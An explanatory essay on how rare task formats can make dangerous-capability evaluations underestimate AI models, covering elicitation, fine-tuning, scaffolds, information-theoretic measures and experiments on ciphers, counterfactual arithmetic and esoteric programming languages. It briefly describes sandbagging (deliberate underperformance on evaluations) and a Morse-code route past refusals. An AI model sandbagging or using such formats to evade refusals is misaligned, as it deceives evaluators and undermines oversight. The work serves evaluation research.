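# Rare task formats and the underestimation of dangerous AI capabilities

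## The claim and the terms it uses

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do work that would help cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent organisations such as METR run them too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Such a framework typically commits the company to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, so a score below that level counts as evidence that the company can release the model without those safeguards.

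Such a score could be too low because a model may have the skill that a hazardous task needs but do badly on the test when the task comes in a form it has rarely encountered. If a little extra training or a better program around the model would fix that, an attacker can reach a level of performance that the testers never saw. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on several conditions that can hold independently of one another.

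### Why a success proves more than a failure

Evaluators can't safely test whether a model would help an amateur build a biological weapon, so they use a proxy task. This is a safe task chosen so that a model unable to do it would also be unable to do the dangerous one. Examples in *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) include scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development and spotting weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the purpose of such testing as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold that unlocks severe harm.

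Completing the proxy task shows that a model can do that task. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have misread the instructions, lacked a tool, or given a correct answer in a format that the grading program rejected. This is why Clymer and colleagues say it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous capability and hard to show that it does not. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reflects this asymmetry in its mathematics by treating test results as estimates of a lower bound on what a model can do.

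Part of the difficulty is ordinary sampling error. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test of whether the true success rate p lies below a safety threshold p₀, given k successes in n independent trials. If there are no successes, the chance of that result when the true rate equals p₀ is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. For a threshold of one success in a hundred, it takes 299 trials to push this chance below 5%. They found that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials for the thresholds that those results' policy claims imply.

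More trials solve that problem but don't rule out the other explanations for failure. The rate p describes a model in one set-up, with one prompt, one set of tools and one way of presenting the task. Running that set-up ten thousand times gives a very precise estimate, but only for that set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the researchers got that performance from the model is really a claim about a testing configuration.

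Some developers treat an inconclusive result as a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. An underestimate does the most damage when a company accepts the low score as accurate.

### From a test score to an upper bound

What a decision-maker wants is an upper bound, meaning a score that a given actor is unlikely to exceed with the same model. A raw test score is not one. Joshua Clymer, the first author of *Safety Cases*, set out what has to happen in between in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post for an AI safety research organisation. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how badly a particular model could score on some measure of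 risk in a particular deployment, and breaks the work into four steps:

1. *Specify a risk metric.* This is the quantity that people actually worry about, for instance the number of backdoors (hidden entry points) that a model slips into a company's code each month.
2. *Construct a proxy task.* The evaluator builds a task that resembles the dangerous one, or that contains easier pieces of it.
3. *Elicit capabilities.* The evaluator works to get the model's best performance on the proxy task.
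4. *Extrapolate.* From the result on the proxy task, the evaluator estimates a bound for the original risk metric.

The third step turns a lower bound into something that might serve as an upper bound, and a failure there carries over unnoticed into the fourth. The effort to make this step is generally called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods that don't require further training: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques improve a model about as much as training it with five to twenty times as much computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measures and the score that a stated amount of further effort would reach.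 The amount has to be stated because a gap that appears after an afternoon's work is different from one that takes a research team a year to find.

For human misuse, Clymer's standard for sufficient effort is what he calls human-bounding elicitation. The evaluator cannot recruit real attackers, so a red team (people paid to behave like attackers) stands in for them, with its own prompts, tools and training. If the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents, its best score is an upper bound on theirs. Evaluators judge whether it is that capable mostly by comparing labour and skill. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the whole likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists.

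The comparison is harder to defend when the methods keep improving after the test. No red team can substitute for the entire machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as techniques advance and withdraw the model if the result changes. That option isn't available for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

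How thorough the test must be also depends on who the attacker is. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through the argument that a model is too weak to assist a serious cyberattack. It accepts limited elicitation if the feared attacker is unsophisticated but requires more thorough elicitation if the attacker is skilled.

### Format and skill

The claim depends on distinguishing skill from format, which a test score combines. Skill is the ability a task requires. Format is how the task presents its information and the form the answer must take.

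*Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (Chapman, 2024) gives a harmless example from chess. It presents the same opening as a standard move list ("1. e4 e5 2. Nc3") and in words (pawn to e4, pawn to e5, knight to c3). Both describe the same position, so the best reply and the chess skill needed to find it are the same. A person who can play from one format can play from the other after a little practice because, Chapman argues, people form a mental picture of the position and reason about that.

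It is not obvious that a language model does anything similar. It learned by predicting text, and recorded chess games are overwhelmingly written as move lists. Here, a format is rare if it seldom appears in the model's training data, whether or not a person would find it strange. Chess games told in sentences are rare in this sense.

Evaluators know this problem well in practice. Beth Barnes, the co-founder of METR, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that testing a model in a different format from the one it was trained on can make it seem much dumber when it is only confused.

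Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's parameters by training it further on chosen examples or tasks. Clymer and colleagues recommend it as a check for hidden capabilities, in which the red team does the proxy tasks itself, records how, and sees whether the model can quickly learn to do the same. They add that researchers do not yet understand the check's assumptions well. Light fine-tuning is fine-tuning that is easily within the means of the actor in question. This is vague by itself, so each use of the term needs a figure, such as the number of examples, the hours of computing or the amount of money.

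The other repair changes the scaffold and leaves the model as it is. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, so that it can try something, see the result and try again. It also sets the format in which the model acts. A scaffold for chess could take a game described in sentences, rewrite it as a move list, pass that to the model and translate the reply back, so the model would never have to read or write the rare format.

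When a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have had a latent skill, which it already possessed but did not show when simply prompted, or it may have learned a taught skill during fine-tuning. As a deliberately trivial example of teaching, Clymer says that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Success after such training would not be evidence of what the model could do before.

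An attacker may not care whether training brought out a latent skill or taught a new one, but teaching is likely to be much harder. Bringing out a latent skill only requires the information needed to connect it to the new format, which harmless examples might provide. Teaching a skill requires demonstrations or a reliable way of scoring attempts, and a novice who wants help with a weapon would struggle to provide either.

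### The claim as four links

With these terms the claim comes apart into four statements:

1. A rare format lowers the score of a model that has the skill.
2. Light fine-tuning or a scaffold recovers the loss cheaply.
3. Hazardous tasks do come in rare formats.
4. Evaluators omit the repair that an attacker would make.

Researchers can use chess or arithmetic to study the first two statements, which are about models. The statement about hazardous tasks is about the world, and it has to be true of the tests as well as the real work. Many tests of hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, which are probably among the most familiar formats to a language model. If the test is in a familiar format and the real task is in a rare one, the test may even overestimate how well the model would do the real task.

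The fourth is about what particular organisations do, and it is false in at least some cases. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, the model handled web pages badly. Barnes and her colleagues expected that somebody would soon build software to fix this, so they had a person act as the browser to keep every task from failing for the same shallow reason. The model could ask this person to describe the page, click a button or type in a field. METR had no access to fine-tuning, so it could not fix the problem that way. Barnes also said that METR had forecast how soon outsiders would get more out of the model than its own testers had, and that what followed was at the low end of those forecasts. This is some evidence against large hidden capabilities, though only for one early model. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*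 (2025), a voluntary code, has since put the standard in writing, asking developers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors.

Refusal and sandbagging also cause low scores, but they are distinct from the effect of a rare format. A model that refuses has the skill and can handle the format, but declines to help because its training discourages harmful answers. A model that sandbags deliberately does worse than it can on an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. A rare format can also make a model more dangerous by getting past its refusals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a problem that came to light only after release.

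### How the links produce a wrong decision

Suppose that a company tests a model on 100 tasks that involve breaking into industrial equipment. The equipment reports its state in an obscure log format. The company's framework sets an alarm threshold at 30%: above that, it will not publish the model's parameters. The model solves 5 of the 100 tasks. (Every number here is invented.)

The result looks solid, because if the model's true success rate in this set-up were 30%, the chance of 5 or fewer successes in 100 independent tasks would be less than one in a billion. The margin of safety, which is the gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, also seems comfortable. The company publishes the model's parameters, which nobody can then recall, as Bengio and colleagues note of open-weight models in general.

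An attacker then spends one day writing a short program that turns the logs into plain English and fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples of the equipment's command language. The model now solves 40% of the tasks. The elicitation gap is 35 percentage points, and the threshold falls between the original score and the new one.

The outcome in this example depends on every one of its conditions. If the model had lacked the skill, the attacker's program would have given clear English to a model that still could not find the flaw. If the repair had needed a specialist team and six months, a state might have managed it, but not a lone criminal. If real equipment had reported in an ordinary format, the 5% would have reflected a badly chosen proxy task, and a test on realistic logs would have exposed the problem at once. If the testers had spent the same day on the same repair,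 they would have measured 40% and kept the parameters private.

The size of the gap matters as much as its existence. If the day's work had raised the score from 5% to 20%, the test would still have underestimated the model fourfold, but the decision to publish would have been right by the company's own rule. With a threshold of 30%, a company that expected a gap of 35 points could not treat any measured score as reassuring, including zero.

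## Theory: how an existing skill can fail to show in a rare format

A language model has to work out from its input what kind of document it is continuing. A rare format makes this harder, which is the simplest theoretical reason why a model might have a skill and not show it. Theorists have studied when a few examples are enough to fix the problem, and have tried to measure how much information fine-tuning supplies when a score goes up. Their work bears on whether a rare format lowers a skilled model's score and whether a few examples or a little fine-tuning can restore it.

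### Recognising the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. One of their prompts lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then breaks off at "Marie Curie was". This sequence is odd because biographies usually follow a nationality with an occupation, not another person's name. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, still ranks "Polish" as the most likely continuation.

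To explain this, Xie and colleagues suppose that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs which words follow which. A model that predicts these documents well must infer the concept as it goes. By Bayes' rule, the probability it assigns to a concept is proportional to how common the concept was in training, multiplied by how probable the prompt would be under that concept. Each example in the prompt raises the odds of the right concept, as long as it adds more evidence than the prompt's oddness takes away. Xie and colleagues proved that under this condition the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. They name the prompt's formatting, such as the separator between examples, as one possible source of oddness.

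In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove a result about how many examples this takes. Their proof assumes that every task makes up at least some minimum share of the training data, since a task with an arbitrarily small share would be "nearly impossible to recognize". Above that minimum, the required number of examples grows slowly, with the logarithm of the task's rarity.

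Some invented numbers show how the two results fit together. Suppose a task makes up one millionth of the training data, so the initial odds against it are about 20 bits (2²⁰ is roughly a million). If each example supplies 5 bits of evidence, four examples bring the odds to even. A task a thousand times rarer starts at about 30 bits and needs only two more examples. But if an awkward format cancels 3 of the 5 bits, the two tasks need 10 and 15 examples instead of 4 and 6. If it cancels all 5, adding examples doesn't help. On this account, a strange format can hurt performance more than the rarity of the task does.

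The guarantee of Wies and colleagues also holds when the labels in the examples are randomly flipped, because the examples only have to identify a task the model has already learned. An attacker might therefore be able to elicit an existing skill with harmless or even wrong examples, provided they looked like the real task. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates this "task recognition" from "task learning", in which the model acquires a new mapping from inputs to answers. Small models could recognize tasks, and larger models and more examples improved recognition little but improved task learning a lot. The separation is an early version of the distinction between latent and taught skills.

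Neither proof covers the hardest part of the rare-format problem, which is whether a skill learned in one format carries over to another. Both assume that the task, in the form used in the prompt, is already one component of the training data. Chess games told in sentences could be a separate component from chess games in move lists. A model that recognises the sentence format would then have only what it learned from games in that format, which might be very little. The skill it gained from move lists helps only if the model represents the two formats in some common way. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the training data as an open question.

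### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out a latent skill or taught a new one. They measure how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

They explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, using the model's current predictions to compress them. The less the model expects an answer, the more bits it takes to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total number of bits she sent is how much data it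 took to get that model to him.

Part of that cost is for detail that even the finished model can't predict. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts this part:

EDL = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of training examples.
- xᵢ is the input of example i, and yᵢ is its label, meaning the right answer.
- θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before fine-tuning, and θᵢ for its parameters after training on the first i examples.
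- ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i before the model trains on it. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 costs 4.
- θ* stands for the parameters when training ends, possibly after several more passes through the same examples.
- L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples from the same source.

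EDL is roughly the area between a falling loss curve and its final level, with loss plotted against examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same picture for a closely related quantity.

Suppose a model has a latent skill and trains on four examples. (The numbers here are invented.) At first it puts most of its probability on a different kind of reply, so the first right answer gets a probability of only 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits. Training on that answer lowers the next three losses to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. The final test loss is 0.5 bits, or a probability of about 71%. The four training losses add up to 6 bits. The trained model would still need 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits for four new answers, so EDL is 6 − 2 = 4 bits.

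Another model lacks the skill but also starts with a loss of 4 bits. Its loss falls evenly to 0.5 bits over 1,000 examples, averaging 2.25 bits and totaling about 2,250. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 leaves an EDL of about 1,750 bits, more than 400 times the first model's. The two models would look the same as each other in a test before fine-tuning and in a test afterwards.

The two cases also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. The model with the latent skill absorbs its 4 bits almost at once and nothing after that, so its EDL per example falls from 0.4 bits with ten examples to 0.04 with a hundred. For the model that has to learn the skill, EDL per example rises from about 0.02 bits with ten examples to 0.18 with a hundred and 1.75 with a thousand. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to tell the two cases apart in practice. A steady fall suggests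 that the skill was latent, and a rise suggests that training taught it. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study, reports finding these patterns in real language models.

A small EDL does not by itself show that a skill was latent. After ten examples the unskilled model has absorbed less than 0.2 bits, but its loss has barely moved. Evaluators have to compare the bits absorbed with the resulting improvement. They also have to look at a wide enough range of training sizes. In another of the paper's models, a skill consists of K separate concepts, and the learner must see each one at least once. EDL per example rises until about 1.8 × K examples and then falls, because later examples repeat concepts the learner has already seen. A tester who started measuring after the peak could mistake this fall for evidence of a latent skill.

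EDL also depends on how the tester trains the model. Donoway and colleagues show that cutting the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, can raise EDL because the model's predictions stay poor for longer. Batch size also affects EDL, because testers usually train on batches of examples and the model predicts every answer in a batch before it is updated on any of them. If the tester in the first illustration used a batch of 32, the untrained model would have to predict all 32 answers at a loss of 4 bits each. With the same final loss, that batch alone would contribute 32 × 3.5 = 112 bits of EDL, compared with 4 bits when the model trained on one example at a time, even though the model and its skill are the same. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence legitimate because some training methods do extract information more efficiently, but they advise holding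 the method fixed in any comparison. No single number of bits can therefore serve as a general cut-off between latent and taught skills.

### Three simplified cases

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what EDL does and doesn't measure. They describe these as "conceptual illustrations" that each isolate one effect, and they chose learning curves that keep the mathematics easy. The models help clarify what could happen with a rare format, but they are not evidence that it happens in real networks.

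**One example can settle which rule applies.** Reasonable replies to the question "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can add will still fail an arithmetic test if it replies "a simple addition problem". It only needs to learn which kind of reply the tester wants, and one worked example may be enough for that. In the toy model, a learner starts with m equally likely rules, so its uncertainty is log₂ m bits. An example that fits only one of the rules removes all of that uncertainty, which is 3 bits if there are eight rules.

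This does not show that unlimited learning from tiny labels is possible, and the paper's claim here is too strong.

On average, a label cannot carry more information about the rule than its own entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is at most 1 bit. Picking one rule out of 1,024 therefore takes at least ten yes-or-no answers on average. Donoway and colleagues write that a label can carry far more information than its entropy, but this is true only of an individual lucky label. The limit matters less for language models, because their training answers are usually strings of many words. One chess move written as a sentence can show the names of the pieces, the word order and the punctuation.

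Very little training can be enough to fix a model's performance on a rare format if the model already has a working way to handle it, because training only has to select that method. If the model has never connected sentences about chess with positions on a board, training has to build the method first.

A large improvement on a rare format barely changes the average loss over a mixed set of inputs. If a rule applies to a share π of all inputs, and learning it lowers the loss on those inputs by Δ bits, the average loss falls by only π × Δ. For example, a rule that lowers the loss by 3.5 bits on 2% of inputs lowers the average by 0.07 bits.

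The same arithmetic applies to test scores. If 2% of a test's items come in a rare format, and a model gets 90% of the ordinary items right and 10% of the rare ones, its overall score is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 10% = 88.4%. If fine-tuning then raises its score on the rare items to 80%, the overall score rises only to 89.8%.

That change of 1.4 points would be hard to notice, because two testers who each drew 1,000 fresh items would typically get overall scores that differed by about as much through chance alone. The change would be clear from the rare items alone, where correct answers would rise from 2 out of 20 to 16 out of 20. An attacker whose work comes entirely in the rare format would get the full 70-point gain. To detect it, evaluators have to report scores by format and include enough items in each.

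Many tasks require both a particular form of reply, such as "The answer is X", and the skill to find X. A model learns the form from a few examples because it is simple, but the skill may take many more. If the tester scores the whole reply, the early gains come mostly from the form and can hide how the skill is changing.

Here is an invented case that uses the paper's assumption of evenly falling losses. The format starts out costing 2 bits per reply and the model masters it over 10 examples. The skill starts at 4 bits and takes 1,000 examples. EDL per example comes out as follows:

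| Training examples | Scoring the whole reply | Scoring only the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.02 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 100 | 0.30 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.01 bits | 2.00 bits |

The right-hand column shows that the model is learning this skill from scratch. But a tester who stopped at 100 examples and scored the whole reply would see EDL per example falling, as it does for a latent skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

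Scoring only the answer solves just part of the problem, because the information given in the task can also be in a rare format. A model that misreads an obscure log file will give a wrong answer even if the tester is lenient about wording. A more promising approach is to teach the format first. An evaluator could fine-tune the model on harmless tasks in the same log format and then run the hazardous test. If the score rose, the hazardous skill was probably latent, since the harmless examples could hardly have taught it. This works only if format and skill are separable, and Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that they may be entangled in real learning.

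### Other ways to count bits

EDL is one of several measures that give different estimates. Researchers can replace Alice and Bob's coding scheme with one in which a teacher model guides a student. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that the Alice-and-Bob scheme typically gives estimates several times larger than the teacher scheme does.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score using that model. The program may contain training examples, parameter changes or just a prompt, so fine-tuning and prompting can be compared on the same scale. With the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) was enough to reach 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems,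 but reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits. A claim that a skill takes "only a few bits" to bring out is therefore incomplete without a target score.

One problem with this measure is that nobody can compute the shortest program. Researchers can only find short ones, and a shorter one may always exist. Every published figure is therefore an upper bound on the complexity, and the skill may be easier to bring out than it looks. The length of a program also leaves out the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, so half a kilobyte could be the result of a long search on a large dataset, which an attacker would also have to carry out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead of bits, which has the same limitation.

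Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to the release of open-weight models. They would measure how much shorter the program for a dangerous task becomes once somebody has the model. If the difference is small, publishing the parameters hardly makes the task easier. They can't yet measure this difference, because that requires estimating the length of the shortest program that works without any model.

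### Making replies likelier or making new ones reachable

Li and Liu (May 2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model could practically do before the extra training, whereas EDL measures what the training supplied. They call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text and could in principle produce nearly anything.

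Their argument uses a formula with the same form as free energy in physics. Training has two aims that pull against each other: to favour replies that earn a high reward, and to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The best compromise is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply, and p₀(y|x) and q(y|x) are the probabilities of that reply before and after training. R(x, y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the formula multiplies the old probability, training can make a rare reply common but can't produce a reply whose original probability was zero.

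The change can be abrupt. Suppose a model gives the right reply in a rare format with probability 1/1,000, and that a right reply earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.2, training raises the probability of the right reply to about 13%. With β = 0.1, it raises it to about 96%. On a benchmark, this would look like a new ability appearing suddenly, although the model could produce the right reply all along. Li and Liu show that fine-tuning on example answers fits the same formula, with the examples taking the place of the reward. The type of training therefore doesn't determine whether it brings out an existing skill or creates a new one.

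They describe four situations:

1. The model already behaves in the desired way fairly reliably, and training makes it more consistent. They say that many cases of format control belong here.
2. The behaviour is rare in a single attempt but turns up in many attempts, and training amplifies it.
3. The behaviour depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Ordinary sampling rarely gets through them all, so progress requires something more, such as search, tools or rewards for partial success.
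4. The behaviour is outside anything the model can produce, and only new information or a different model will help.

This suggests testing the original model by letting it try many times, which requires no training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the model with a 1/1,000 chance, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1,000 is about 63%, so enough attempts would reveal the skill. The test is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%.

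Whether many attempts help an attacker depends on the task. Someone attacking a computer system can often check automatically whether an attempt worked, so one success in 1,000 may be enough. A novice with 1,000 versions of a laboratory procedure has no easy way to pick out the right one. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no single correct estimate, because it varies with the model, the sampling method, the signal for judging success and the computing budget.

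The two accounts can disagree when a model has a skill but struggles with the format. Suppose a model has to issue 20 commands in an unfamiliar syntax. It always knows what to do next, but it gets the syntax right only half the time, and one mistake ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. The task is beyond the model's ability by Li and Liu's criterion. But the syntax adds only 1 bit per command to the model's log loss, or 20 bits over a complete worked example, and a little fine-tuning could correct the errors. If accuracy on each command rose to 99%, the model would finish 82% of the time.

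By EDL, the measure of Donoway and colleagues, that repair would look like eliciting a latent skill. Li and Liu would have reason to call it creation, since it brings an unreachable task within reach. A scaffold that translated the commands would have the same effect without any training, so EDL would not apply to it. For an evaluator, the effort the repair takes matters more than its name, and an evaluator could infer very little about that effort from a pass@1,000 of nearly zero in this case.

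## Experiments on how models perform in rare formats

Xie and colleagues suppose that a language model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. If so, it should do worse on an unusual version of a task it can already do. Since 2023, researchers have tested this prediction with ciphers, arithmetic, puzzles and computer programs, varying how common a task's format is while trying to keep its difficulty the same. None of these tasks are hazardous, so the results are evidence only about whether a rare format lowers a skilled model's score.

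### Common and rare versions of the same task

Language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected this training to affect accuracy even on tasks with a single right answer, where it shouldn't matter how common a piece of text is. They predicted that accuracy would fall when the task is rare, when the right answer is an improbable string of words, and when the input is improbable. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, deliberately choosing ones on which the models make mistakes, because a model that gets everything right can't show these effects.

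One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears in internet text more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12, but the decoding procedure is the same. In one example, the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded the 13-place version correctly, but it decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but almost unrelated to the input.

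Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 translated English into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, and into a rare variant with 23%. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When told to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a probable piece of text. It decoded the cipher with 51% accuracy when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, give an example with a larger gap from the same line of work. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when there were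 30 of them and 17% when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded messages instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

I would not read all of these as evidence of hidden skill.

Comparing the two shifts comes close to testing the effect of format rarity, because the steps are identical and only their familiarity differs. The gap between 51% on probable sentences and 13% on improbable ones may have another explanation. GPT-4 may have guessed the letters it decoded wrongly, which is easier in a probable sentence, as a person does with a smudged message. If so, the probable sentences made it look better at decoding than it was, and 13% was the fairer measure of its skill.

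In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. The probability of the answer still made a large difference, with o1's accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%.

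Scores that high leave no room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They asked o1 to sort lists in which every word began with "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also gave it ciphers with less probable messages, and it again did better with the 13-place shift than the 12-place one.

On acronyms and ciphers, o1's reasoning also used far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for the rare version than for the common one, even where accuracy was nearly identical. Token use barely differed on the other three pairs of tasks. An evaluator who capped the length of o1's reasoning might therefore find an accuracy gap between formats that an evaluator who allowed longer reasoning would miss.

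### Rarity and difficulty

A rare format may also be harder than a common one, in which case a low score is partly a fair measure of the model's ability. This problem affects a second line of experiments, which began when Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 tasks. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, run Python programs in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and find chords on a guitar with unusual tuning. The general method of solving each task stayed the same, but the right answers changed.

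A model could fail an altered task simply by overlooking the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easy question to each task, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did much worse on the altered tasks. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 also did much worse, but they did less well on the checks, so their failures are harder to interpret. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still beat random guessing, so some of their skill carried over.

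The arithmetic results are the best evidence that rarity itself hurts performance. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but much less common. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 might be harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and that base 9 might be harder because its sums are longer on average. But by the same reasoning, base 16 should be harder than base 11 and base 8 harder than base 9, so if difficulty explained the results, the models would have done worse in bases 8 and 16.

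Including as many as 16 worked examples in the prompt reduced GPT-4's losses in bases 9, 11 and 16, but the losses remained substantial and the improvement was levelling off. These results don't show what effect fine-tuning would have had.

The difficulty problem is more serious for other tasks. A musician who has to name the seventh note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that worked this way would do worse in the unfamiliar key even if it were completely fluent in the notation.

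Two other groups of critics took the same approach to analogy puzzles, using a shuffled alphabet. One such alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w. A puzzle might change "x y l k" to "x y l w", replacing the last letter with the next one in the shuffled alphabet, and the solver has to make the same change to another string. GPT-4 did worse than people on these puzzles, and the critics took this as a sign that it could only handle analogies resembling its training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with a test of their own in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*.

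Webb and colleagues offered a different explanation. Solving these puzzles requires counting to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions of letters without being told to, and its score rose to roughly the human level.

The version without code had to give only its answer, though, while the version with code could reason at length and usually did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra reasoning. Webb and colleagues also marked the longer responses by hand, so they used 120 puzzles instead of 600.

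Even so, their explanation matters for dangerous capability evaluations. If a model fails only because a format is unfamiliar, a few examples or some fine-tuning might be enough. If the format requires counting, which the model does badly, more examples may help little, but a counting tool could solve the problem. An evaluator who tried only one of these fixes could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the dangerous capability.

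### Rare programming languages

Programming languages separate skill from format more cleanly, because the same problem can be solved in any of them. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets match. In Python or JavaScript, the best models solved all 80. The models then had to solve them in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays.

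No model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of these languages, even with the documentation in its prompt. Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Eight attempts at each problem raised GPT-5.4's average from 1.5% to 2.5%. The best results came from showing the model what its program had done and letting it revise the program up to five times.

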